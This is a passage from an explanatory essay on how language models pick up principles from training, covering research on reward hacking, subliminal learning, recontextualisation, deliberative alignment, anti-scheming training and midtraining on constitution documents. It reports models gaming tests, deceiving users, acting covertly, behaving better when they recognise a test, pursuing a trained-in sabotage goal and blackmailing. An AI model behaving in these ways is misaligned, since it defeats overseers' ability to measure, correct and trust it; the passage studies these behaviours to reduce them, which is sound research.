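Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, demonstrated this with a bad instruction. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was always wrong. For example, one problem asked for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those numbers as a special case. This is a form of reward hacking, or gaming, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it is supposed to measure. The procedure had three steps:

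1. The model answered each problem ten times under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It gamed the tests in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers removed every gaming answer and picked one of the remaining answers to each problem at random.
3. They deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the result, which came to only 146 examples.

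On new problems from the same source, the trained model gamed the tests significantly more often than before training. The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on only answers that gamed the tests. When the researchers kept the system prompt and trained on honest answers, gaming fell, so deleting the prompt reversed the effect of training on honest answers. The instructions that Kutasov and colleagues deleted also changed what a student learned from well-behaved answers, but for the better.

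The training examples included the model's reasoning as well as its code, and the reasoning often reflected the deleted prompt. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. In one example, the model considers adding a condition to get around the incorrect test, then decides to write the correct function first and does so. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious. In a random sample of ten examples, Azarbal judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

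One objection from readers of the post was that a language model had done the filtering and could have missed some answers that gamed the tests. Azarbal replied that the dataset was small enough for the researchers to check much of it by hand, and that they had removed the two or three special-cased solutions they found. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and the researchers didn't need a judge to identify the one that gamed the tests.

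The filter might also have changed the mix of problems. If it mostly removed problems that were easy to game, the remaining examples would show a model talking about gaming where gaming made little sense. Sampling ten answers per problem makes this less likely, because even a problem that the model usually gamed would often yield at least one honest answer.

A third objection was that the model trained on gaming answers had kept the encouraging prompt during training, so it could have learned to game only when told to. This is a fair point, and it weakens the "nearly as large" comparison. With the prompt deleted, training on gaming answers produced a larger rise than training on honest ones. But the main finding, the rise over the untrained model, doesn't depend on either comparison.

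The experiment doesn't show which part of the answers caused the effect. The obvious test is to train on the code without the reasoning, which the researchers agreed would be valuable but had not done. Azarbal predicted that halving the share of examples that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in other models. Azarbal later described two likely sources of the effect, the suspicious reasoning and a less visible trace of the prompt in everything the model wrote.

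### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues named this less visible channel "subliminal learning" in 2025. In their best-known experiment, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a teacher model gets a system prompt stating that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and a student built on the same model trains on the rest without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

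Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but less consistently in open models. To find out why, Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Its rank sets how complex the change can be. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Both effects weakened at higher and lower ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

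The effect also depended on the system prompt, even though the prompts had nothing to do with animals. This table shows how often a Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
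|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The model trained with "You are ChatGPT" in its system prompt mentioned wolves in nearly every answer when those words were present, and almost never under its default prompt. Nief and colleagues traced the effect to specific words. In models trained under the default prompt, applying the added weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the preference, while applying them everywhere else did not. A disposition can therefore depend on a surface feature too, and a developer who tests a student under a different system prompt from the one used in training could miss it.

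### Why would numbers carry a preference?

Some algebra shows why it matters that teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose both begin with weights θ₀, and training on some trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The student then takes one small training step to bring its output on some input x closer to the teacher's, as measured by squared error. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The two outputs differ by approximately J d, so the student's step is

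Δ = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

d · Δ = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

This overlap can't be negative, whatever x is. Even an input unrelated to the trait never pushes the student away from the teacher's change, and usually pushes the student slightly towards it. If d was a step that reduced a loss measuring the trait, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it the same. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its derivatives no longer match the teacher's, and the overlap can have either sign.

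Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines. It covers a single small training step and a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't predict the effect's strength after thousands of steps. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that weights matter more than meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

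When a prompt gives the teacher its trait, the teacher's weights don't change, and a different argument applies. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, point out that this is context distillation on unrelated requests. They take its usual loss, keep the model's weights fixed, and ask which system prompt s would make the teacher's answers most probable. If the teacher's real prompt was s*, the part of the expected loss that depends on s is

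average of KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

This quantity is zero when s is the real prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With unlimited unfiltered data, the answers therefore identify the prompt that produced them, even if they are all lists of numbers.

In the earlier calculation, deletion requests could not distinguish the principle from the correlate, but that calculation counted only whether the assistant asked. A teacher told to worry about irreversible actions would probably word its questions slightly differently from one told to watch for the word "delete", so the full text of the answers contains evidence about which instruction the teacher had. But the loss doesn't make a student apply that evidence to emails.

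Hu and colleagues also tried to recover the prompt. Their method first finds 128 vectors that maximize the probability of the training data when used in place of a system prompt. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and builds the reply sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit the data. They ran it 20 times on number lists from a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 runs. Used as system prompts, the recovered texts made the model choose that animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts and 5% for Qwen's default. GPT-5.4-mini tried to guess the prompt from examples of the data and the scores of its earlier guesses. It never named the animal, and one of its guesses described the teacher as a strict solver of number puzzles.

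### When the student fails to learn it

The same method identified the teacher's preferred animal from the number lists of two Llama models, even though standard training on those lists barely changed the student. Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual training makes it hard for a student to learn anything that works like a system prompt. They tried adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt in both training and testing. Separately, they tried training only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into numbers for the rest of the network to process. Both changes strengthened the effect and produced it in the Llama models as well. Training the embedding matrix doesn't involve LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' title is probably too narrow, although their evidence that the effect is fragile still holds.

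Even when a student fails to follow a principle, the training data may therefore still contain a trace of it, in a form that this training procedure can't use. Developers who want the student to learn a good principle could try different procedures on the same transcripts, though nobody has yet shown that the changes that help with animal preferences also help with a principle like asking before taking irreversible actions.

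Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student share a base model. But Hu and colleagues cite work by Andrew Draganov and others in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a wide range of subjects. Selecting from existing data can have a similar effect. A method called Logit-Linear Selection starts with pairs of answers, with one in each pair already marked as better. It measures how much a system prompt, such as one telling a model to be extremely sycophantic, increases a teacher's preference for the marked answer, then keeps the pairs with the largest increases.

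Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs in this way. Training on them increased the trait in other models, including ones from unrelated families. The teacher wrote none of the answers, and its prompt affected only which ones the students saw. A developer who selects transcripts with a prompted model may therefore also select for things no reader would notice.

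Azarbal and colleagues tested whether the effect in the gaming experiment was subliminal by training other OpenAI models on the same honest answers from GPT-4o-mini. Gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed the tests a lot to begin with. In every model, though, deleting the encouraging prompt led to more gaming than leaving it in. They concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal, because a subliminal signal should not have carried over to different models.

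That inference was stronger in August 2025 than it is now, because later work has found some subliminal effects that transfer between models. The conclusion still seems likely, since half of the examples openly discussed the tests. The mixed results make sense if the examples teach a model both to think about gaming the tests and to decide against it. A model that rarely thought about gaming would mainly learn to think about it, while one that already gamed the tests often would mainly learn to stop.

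### Why the direction of the contrast matters

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) treats context distillation as one case of recontextualisation, a broader method in which a model produces answers under one prompt and trains on them under another. The model learns to behave under the second prompt as it did under the first, so what it learns depends on how the two prompts differ.

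A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that the log-odds of gaming a test are b + e, where b is the model's general tendency and e is the effect of its prompt. If training changes only b, its new value is

b′ = b + e(prompt when answering) − e(prompt when training)

Suppose the model games 20% of tests under a neutral prompt, an encouraging prompt adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and a discouraging one subtracts 1.5. These invented numbers give the following results:

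| Prompt when answering | Prompt when training | Gaming afterwards, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | Encouraging | 1% |
| Discouraging | Neutral | 5% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 20% |
| Encouraging | Neutral | 53% |
| Encouraging | Discouraging | 83% |

The middle row applies whenever the two prompts are the same. In the model, only the rate of gaming in the training data matters. That rate was zero in the experiment with honest answers, so gaming should have nearly vanished. It rose instead, because the encouraging prompt had also affected the reasoning, which the filter didn't cover.

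Azarbal and colleagues used a contrast between the prompt for generating answers and the prompt for training to protect models from flawed rewards. In one experiment, users asked GPT-4.1-mini for help and mentioned a measure that was easy to game, such as a count of keywords. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each request and trained the model on the one that scored best on that measure. When they used the same prompt for generating and training, gaming increased, even if the prompt told the model not to exploit the measure. Gaming fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the one used to generate the answers.

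A prompt that forbids gaming a measure can lead to more gaming. Picking the best of 50 answers by a bad measure tends to select answers that gamed it despite the instruction, and training on those answers with the instruction in place teaches the model to disobey it. If the training prompt permits gaming instead, the same answers no longer show disobedience. Avoiding this effect is a reason to remove a rule before training, separate from saving space in the prompt.

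Another experiment rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for deceiving users whenever a lie detector failed to notice, and the detector missed 30% of lies. Ordinary training raised the model's rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points. When the model answered under an instruction to be honest, and the instruction was removed for training, the rate fell by 1.7 points. This second method is context distillation of a principle with a reward added. The instruction's call for honesty wasn't the only thing that helped, since even random instructions sometimes reduced deception in this kind of training. Any mismatch between the prompts used for answering and training limited how far the model could change.

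Recontextualisation is less useful when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%. Recontextualisation, in which models answered under a neutral prompt and were then trained on those answers under an instruction to lie, reduced it to 6.0%.

Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the student may also subliminally infer the difference between the two prompts and behave as if a stricter prompt were present. Hu and colleagues' argument makes this plausible, because the answers contain evidence of the prompt that produced them. In the running example, a developer might worry that a grader rewards the assistant for finishing quickly. Generating the answers with the principle in the prompt, then deleting it before training, should offer some protection, even on requests where the grader favours acting without asking.

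A developer can easily make the opposite mistake by accident. Suppose the developer tells the teacher to finish every task as fast as possible, throws out each transcript in which it took an irreversible step without permission, and trains the student on the rest with the instruction deleted. Every remaining transcript would follow the principle of asking before irreversible steps. But if the teacher's reasoning often includes complaints that asking will slow it down, the student may learn to treat asking as an obstacle.

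A strong contrast can also weaken a model's obedience to its prompt. In the lie detector experiment, every answer in training followed an instruction to lie, though only 25% of the model's answers were deceptive at the start. A student could learn from this that it doesn't have to do what its prompt says. Azarbal and colleagues found small declines in instruction following, and the trained models were harder to make misbehave on request. Deleting a rule from the training prompt should carry less of this risk, because it leaves no instruction for the answers to contradict.

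## Does teaching the reasons or the text of the rule help?

When a set of answers fits several rules, a developer can add training data that fits only one of them. The developer can leave the teacher's reasoning about the rule in the transcripts, or train the model on documents that state and explain the rule, usually before training it on any answers.

### Leaving the reasoning in

In the experiment on gaming tests, the student learned a bad instruction from the teacher's reasoning, so a student should be able to learn a good one the same way. Suppose the office assistant writes out its reasoning before it acts. Asked to delete the only copy of a report, it might write "there is no backup, so this can't be undone" and then ask. Asking fits both the principle and the correlate, "ask when the request says delete", but the reasoning fits the principle much better. If the assistant would mention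 reversibility in 80% of such answers under the principle and 5% under the correlate (invented numbers), each mention provides ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8 nats, of evidence for the principle. An ordinary deletion would then provide almost as much evidence as a divergent case did in the earlier calculation. A real student could still learn to write the sentence only before deletions.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method of this kind, which Melody Guan and colleagues developed for the company's reasoning models. These models, such as o1, write out a chain of thought before they answer. The method has four steps:

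1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it safety-related requests with the relevant part of a written safety specification in the system prompt. Collect its reasoning and answers, and filter them with a grader that can read the specification.
3. Delete the specification, and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the same grader scores the model's new answers.

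The second and third steps of deliberative alignment are context distillation with the reasoning kept. OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, where the student has to infer the standard from examples. In deliberative alignment, the reasoning refers to the policy and often repeats it, so the student trains on much of the policy's content. In one example, a user encodes a request for an untraceable way to pay for an adult website. o1 decodes the message, considers the policy on helping people break the law, and declines.

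o1 was better than GPT-4o and two other companies' models at refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. But these models differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the specification.

A student trained like this can learn the text literally. *SIGMA* (2026) compares the reasoning of three models on one test item. The version fine-tuned on reasoning about a specification recited the labels and wording of its clauses in its reasoning and even in its answer to the user, although the specification was no longer in the prompt. This is good evidence that the text is in the weights. It is only weak evidence that the text decided the answer, because the original model also behaved safely on this item while reasoning about professional credibility instead.

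Example cases may also be better to reason about than a list of rules. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that telling models to refer to detailed safety codes made them consistently less helpful and only sometimes less harmful. Training them to reason about example cases made them less harmful and less likely to refuse harmless requests. The paper concludes that varied cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules. That is plausible, but the rules were given in a prompt, while the cases were used in training. For the office assistant, a useful case might be an announcement that went to the wrong customers, with an explanation of why a correction couldn't fully repair the damage.

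### A test far from the training data

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined how far deliberative alignment generalises. They wrote a specification against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives an abridged version. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, follow the rules in unfamiliar situations and reject excuses such as the greater good.

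The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini on a narrow set of situations that tempted them to break rules in secret. They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately. These covered sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance, in settings that ranged from software engineering to games. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports these results:

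| Share of runs | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The training greatly reduced covert actions, and it also reduced kinds of misconduct that it didn't include. In new environments, the trained models quoted the principles and applied them. In rare but serious failures, a model ignored the specification, or reasoned about it and acted covertly anyway. In a few cases, a model invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the specification from that of practice at resisting temptation.

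The result in the second row of the table casts doubt on the one in the first. o3 acted covertly more often when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they recognise a test.

A rough calculation suggests that the rise in stated test awareness can explain only part of the drop in covert actions. In o3, covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, while mentions of testing rose by 2.2 points. In o4-mini, the changes were 8.4 and 4.6 points, so greater awareness could account for about half of the improvement. This calculation leaves out cases where a model recognised a test without saying so. Ordinary training can also raise awareness. In an OpenAI run with no safety training, the share of answers that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0%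 to 20.6%.

OpenAI also tested for deception in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. Training reduced the share of deceptive answers from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those above, but they are a good reason not to expect a thirtyfold improvement in ordinary use.

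In another experiment, the researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. Apollo Research found that this training mostly suppressed the goal, although further probing still found cases in which the model broke the principles to pursue it. In the o4-mini without the sabotage goal, later training in skills such as coding raised the rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the model began to treat the principles slightly more like suggestions. These changes are small, but companies do a lot of such training.

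### Documents that state and explain the rule

The second remedy is midtraining, which happens between a model's pre-training and its fine-tuning as an assistant. The model trains on ordinary-looking documents without user requests, such as articles, memos or stories, in which the rule is part of the background. This is meant to make the model interpret its later training in light of the documents. For example, an assistant trained on documents about why people ask before irreversible actions might treat the deletion transcripts as instances of that principle.

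Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on advice about users' dilemmas worked because the advice explained the ethical reasoning behind its answers. They then generated documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that follow it, trained base models on them, and fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations. With a large, well-made set that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model that had the same kind of chat training but no training on the documents or stories.

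The stories didn't describe blackmail or similar temptations, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. They included the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, so the model could read why the characters acted as they did. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered. Many stories portrayed good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but the researchers say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

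They also rewrote the documents as conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. The documents taught the facts of the constitution better than the conversations did. One suggested reason is that a model usually learns facts from documents, whereas a conversation might teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself.

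The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly internalised the text. The correlation is encouraging, but more training on a mixture of documents and stories could improve all three scores even if the recalled facts did not affect behaviour.

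Another result suggests that the models hadn't fully applied the constitution to themselves. They answered differently when asked "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". The gap remained when later training included answers in line with the constitution, and even Claude Opus 4.5 had it. Such a model has learned about a character called Claude but doesn't always answer as that character. An office assistant could similarly learn from documents that good assistants ask before taking irreversible actions, yet still take them without asking.

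Documents can also teach a motive that their writer didn't intend. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an earlier project by Hu, Wright and colleagues, used one set of documents in which Claude never games its rewards and another in which it often does. Neither set demonstrated the behaviour. Training a small Claude model on the first set lowered its rate of gaming from 4.1% to 2.9%, while training it on the second raised the rate to 7.2%. But the first set also made the largest model tested reason about getting reward in 2.2% of its answers, up from 0.5%. The researchers attribute such increases to documents that argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

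A developer who teaches reasons might justify asking by pointing to customers' complaints. That could teach the model to avoid blame, which would give it no reason to ask when nobody is likely to notice.

### Does the effect last?

Hu, Wright and colleagues found that more realistic later training removed the worst effects of the documents and greatly weakened most of the others. The effects lasted better through reinforcement learning than through fine-tuning on other people's answers, perhaps because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own writing.

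Kutasov and colleagues had better results. They applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on constitution documents. The benefits of the documents persisted and added to those of the reinforcement learning. However, that training used environments that, like the documents, were meant to make models less harmful.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects survived later chat and preference training, and most of the benefit came from documents added in the final 10% of the base model's training. OpenAI ran a harder test in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), using the midtraining part of this data on a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose well,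 another on the same number in which they choose badly, and a third on none. It then trained all three on reasoning problems, mostly in maths and coding, without any safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. On most of the seven chat tests, the well-behaved and badly behaved documents gave similar results, both at least as good as using no documents. On one broad test of concern for people's wellbeing, the badly behaved documents gave the better result. When the models acted as agents, the three versions had about the same average score.

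If documents about misbehaving AIs help as much as documents about well-behaved ones, the model can't simply be copying the characters. OpenAI suggests that both sets may make alignment more prominent to the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more easily. The study used fictional scenarios, so it is weaker evidence about documents that explain a constitution. OpenAI adds that using different documents, using more of them, or training on them earlier might work better, and that documents of this kind might make models more aware of being tested.

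One researcher who worked on the original dataset read the results more favourably. The differences on the multiple-choice questions had survived a lot of reinforcement learning, and scores had improved on a few agentic tests close to the subject of the documents. The researcher agreed that most of the effect seemed to come from making the relevant ideas more prominent, and that documents describing behaviour do not easily change what agents do. But the dataset had taken only about three days to make, so a better one might do more.

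The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic trained on documents about principles and then reinforced those principles in later training, whereas OpenAI trained on scenarios and then on other subjects. Neither tested what happens when the later training favours a different rule.

### A charter and a rival motive

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran that test in September 2026. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk may follow a charter, which decides by rules about qualifications and fair turns, or may choose the cheapest crew to make the most profit. This is one of the training examples, for a voyage of difficulty 4:

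| Crew | Skill | Total price in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

The charter requires a crew's skill to at least match the difficulty, so a clerk who follows it would choose Kest. Kest is also the cheapest, so a clerk who wanted profit would make the same choice. If Kest charged 160 coins more, the clerk following the charter would still choose Kest, but the one who wanted profit would choose Uvara.

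The researchers had models write large collections of memos, reports and other documents about clerks who follow the charter, and matching collections about clerks who maximise profit. They trained base models on one or the other, mixed with ordinary text, and trained a control model on ordinary text alone. They then gave each model some general training as an assistant and taught it the task with 8,192 demonstrations that gave the chosen crew without explanation. They tested the models on voyages where following the charter and maximising profit favour different crews.

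The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, chose the charter's crew. Training for the first two rows used 190 million tokens of documents. In the last two columns, 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) favoured one motive over the other.

| Documents about | All demonstrations fit both | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
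| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |
| Neither | 37% | 5% | 77% |

The first column shows a clear success for midtraining. The demonstrations were identical, and the motive the model learned from them depended on the documents. This is close to what a developer who has only deletion transcripts would want.

In the second column, 164 demonstrations nearly undo the effect of the charter documents. The model followed the charter only eight points more often than the control did. With five times as many document tokens, it still followed the charter only 17% of the time. The documents also lost most of their effect in two smaller Gemma models, while the smallest Gemma model tested didn't respond to them even without conflicting demonstrations. The profit documents kept more of their effect. After 164 demonstrations favouring the charter, the model trained on those documents still chose profit 46% of the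 time and the charter 38%.

A model that switches to profit is responding sensibly to its demonstrations, even though only 2% of them distinguish the two motives. All of that 2% favoured profit, and the other 98% fit both motives. With the 5% error rate used earlier, the ideal learner would count each of the 164 distinguishing demonstrations as 2.9 nats of evidence against the charter, or about 480 nats in all. Even a million-to-one prior belief in the charter would offset only 14 nats. The developer may, however, have included those 164 demonstrations by mistake.

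A further experiment is stronger evidence that the motives were fragile. The researchers used 80% ambiguous demonstrations, 10% that favoured the charter and 10% that favoured profit. The unambiguous demonstrations were evenly split, so the documents could have broken the tie, but most of their effect disappeared.

In the last column, 164 demonstrations raised charter-following from 37% to 77% without any charter documents. The documents alone raised it to 90%, but took 190 million tokens. If a developer can write examples where a principle and its correlate diverge, starting with a modest number of them should take much less training data.

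Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's crew cost. Models trained on ambiguous demonstrations kept following the charter as the price rose, but after training on the 164 profit demonstrations, the model followed it less and less. In conversation, however, the two models knew the charter equally well and were about equally likely to prefer following rules to making a profit. In a separate test on a Gemma model, putting the charter's full rules in the prompt made a significant difference, but a reminder to follow the charter by name did not.

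Replacing the demonstrations with reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect. Without written reasoning, the charter-trained model was only eight percentage points more likely than the control to follow the charter, and both usually chose profit. Another version, which could reason first, often used charter phrases it had seen only in the documents to narrow the choice, but then picked the profitable crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

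Baines and colleagues also describe work with similar limits. They report that Desiree Cho and colleagues found in 2026 that midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings, but had weaker effects when models had to resist active pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

### Rules that the documents describe but nobody demonstrates

A developer can't demonstrate every kind of irreversible action, so the more important hope is that documents will cover the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this with seven charter rules that can decide between crews. All seven appeared in the documents, but only five affected the answers in the demonstrations. One of the other two disqualified a crew that had already completed three voyages that week, and the other broke certain ties in favour of the crew with more deferrals that quarter. This time, every demonstration favoured the charter over profit.

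The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. With the documents, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two rules in 53% of relevant cases, up from 19%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model applied them in 37%, up from 26%. Despite these gains, neither model followed those two rules reliably.

Part of the gain came from worked cases in the documents. About half of the documents contained one, while the rest only described how clerks apply a rule. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated rules with more description, the gains shrank in both models. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on documents with no worked cases and on the ambiguous demonstrations. It followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 22% with no charter documents and 65% when the documents included worked cases.

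A second invented setting gave a less expected result. The researchers trained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the Python programming language with odd rules. Later demonstrations included four of the rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, but left out four others, such as writing AND in capitals and putting underscores in large numbers. The table shows how often models used the rules in questions designed to require them.

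| Model | Demonstrated rules, before | After 1,024 examples | Other rules, before | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion weights | 16.0% | 82.6% | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma, 31 billion | 38.7% | 87.7% | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM, 110 billion | 75.8% | 91.2% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

The demonstrations taught the models four rules but made them use the other four less. This may be because the example programs never needed the other rules, so the models saw up to a thousand programs in the new language without a capitalised AND. Similarly, an assistant might learn from documents that the principle also covers emails, then gradually lose that knowledge as it trains on transcripts that contain only deletions.

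The models' success on programming problems rose even when the reference solutions used rules that had not been demonstrated, because the models usually found ways around those rules, such as multiplying two matrices without the language's special operator. Baines and colleagues warn against taking success at a task as evidence that a model has adopted a rule.

In one version with reinforcement learning, use of the undemonstrated rules rose but levelled off at around 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules exceeded 70%. That model started with very low scores on both kinds, so it had less knowledge to lose.

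### Do documents change what the examples teach?

Documents might influence a model directly, or they might change what it learns from later examples. Only the second effect would help a developer whose transcripts fit two rules. Baines and colleagues looked for it by reproducing experiments that Chloe Li and colleagues had published under the name "model spec midtraining". Some documents linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability, and others linked it to America. The models then trained on examples that favoured cream cheese, or skipped that step. If T is the strength of the trait that the documents promote, the quantity of interest is

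interaction = [T(documents, examples) − T(no documents, examples)] − [T(documents, no examples) − T(no documents, no examples)]

The interaction is positive when the documents have more effect with the examples than without them. Across six models and two traits, six of the 12 interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The interaction also varied between traits within a model. Mistral's Nemo had the largest interaction for affordability (0.199) and almost none for America (0.010).

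A second reproduction, which combined both remedies by using documents about a specification and answers that included reasoning, was more favourable. In Qwen2.5-32B, the documents reduced misconduct in honeypots from 44% to 6%. When 2% of the answers violated the specification, misconduct rose to 31% with the documents and 65% without them. The bad answers therefore added slightly more misconduct with the documents (25 percentage points) than without them (21). With 20% bad answers, the model trained on the documents misbehaved as often as one trained on neither the documents nor the specification-based answers. Qwen3-32B reached that level only at 80%.

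Baines and colleagues caution that they used few model families, mostly trained each version once, and studied a simple invented task. Their general assistant training was much shorter than a company's, and they expect AI companies to have better methods. These are good reasons not to treat 13% or 53% as predictions about a commercial model.

The charter is also a better test of learning a rule's text than of learning its reasons. It draws loosely on fairness, but nobody could infer from fairness that the crew with the lower registry rank should win a final tie, so a model has to remember that rule. But somebody who understands why people ask before irreversible actions can see that the reason also applies to a mass email. To find out whether reasons help, researchers could give one model documents with the principle alone and another model equally long documents with the principle and its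 reasons, keeping the number of worked cases the same. They could then test both models on kinds of action that appear in neither the documents nor the transcripts.

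## Can people state a rule they have picked up from examples?

The clerk model trained on charter documents could describe the charter in conversation but still chose crews for profit. People who learn from examples tend to have the opposite problem, because they can apply more than they can explain. Dienes and colleagues had volunteers memorise strings from the standard grammar and then sort new ones. Those who had studied only legal strings sorted 65% correctly. The researchers then asked them to describe every rule and strategy they had used, even doubtful ones, and calculated that a person applying only these rules would have sorted 55% correctly. The stated rules therefore accounted for 5 of the 15 percentage points above chance. People who stated better rules were no better at sorting (a correlation of 0.03).

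Some of the missing ten points may come from the scoring. The researchers left out advice too vague to apply, such as sounding out a string to see if it makes a word, though such advice may have helped the person who gave it.

Control tasks show a similar gap. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984), people changed one input to a simulated sugar factory to bring its output to a target and keep it there. They then answered a written questionnaire that tested their knowledge of the task. According to Augusto's (2011) summary of this line of research in *Unconscious knowledge*, practice improved people's control of the system but not their answers to questions about it, whereas verbal instruction improved only their answers.

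The rule doesn't have to be complicated for this to happen. In an experiment by Hayes and Broadbent, which Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, describe, people tried to make a computer "person" friendly. Attitudes ran from 1 (very unfriendly) to 12 (loving). If I(t) is the attitude a player chose on trial t, the computer's attitude O(t) was

O(t) = I(t) − 2 + r in the immediate version

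O(t) = I(t − 1) − 2 + r in the delayed version

where r was −1, 0 or 1 at random. Players of the immediate version could explain it very accurately. Players of the delayed version reached about the same level of control, after 50 trials instead of 30, but explained it very poorly. The two rules are equally short, so length alone can't be what makes a rule hard to state.

### Two tests of unconscious knowledge

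People who can't explain an answer may still know that it is right. *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically* (1995) used two tests based on people's confidence to check whether they do.

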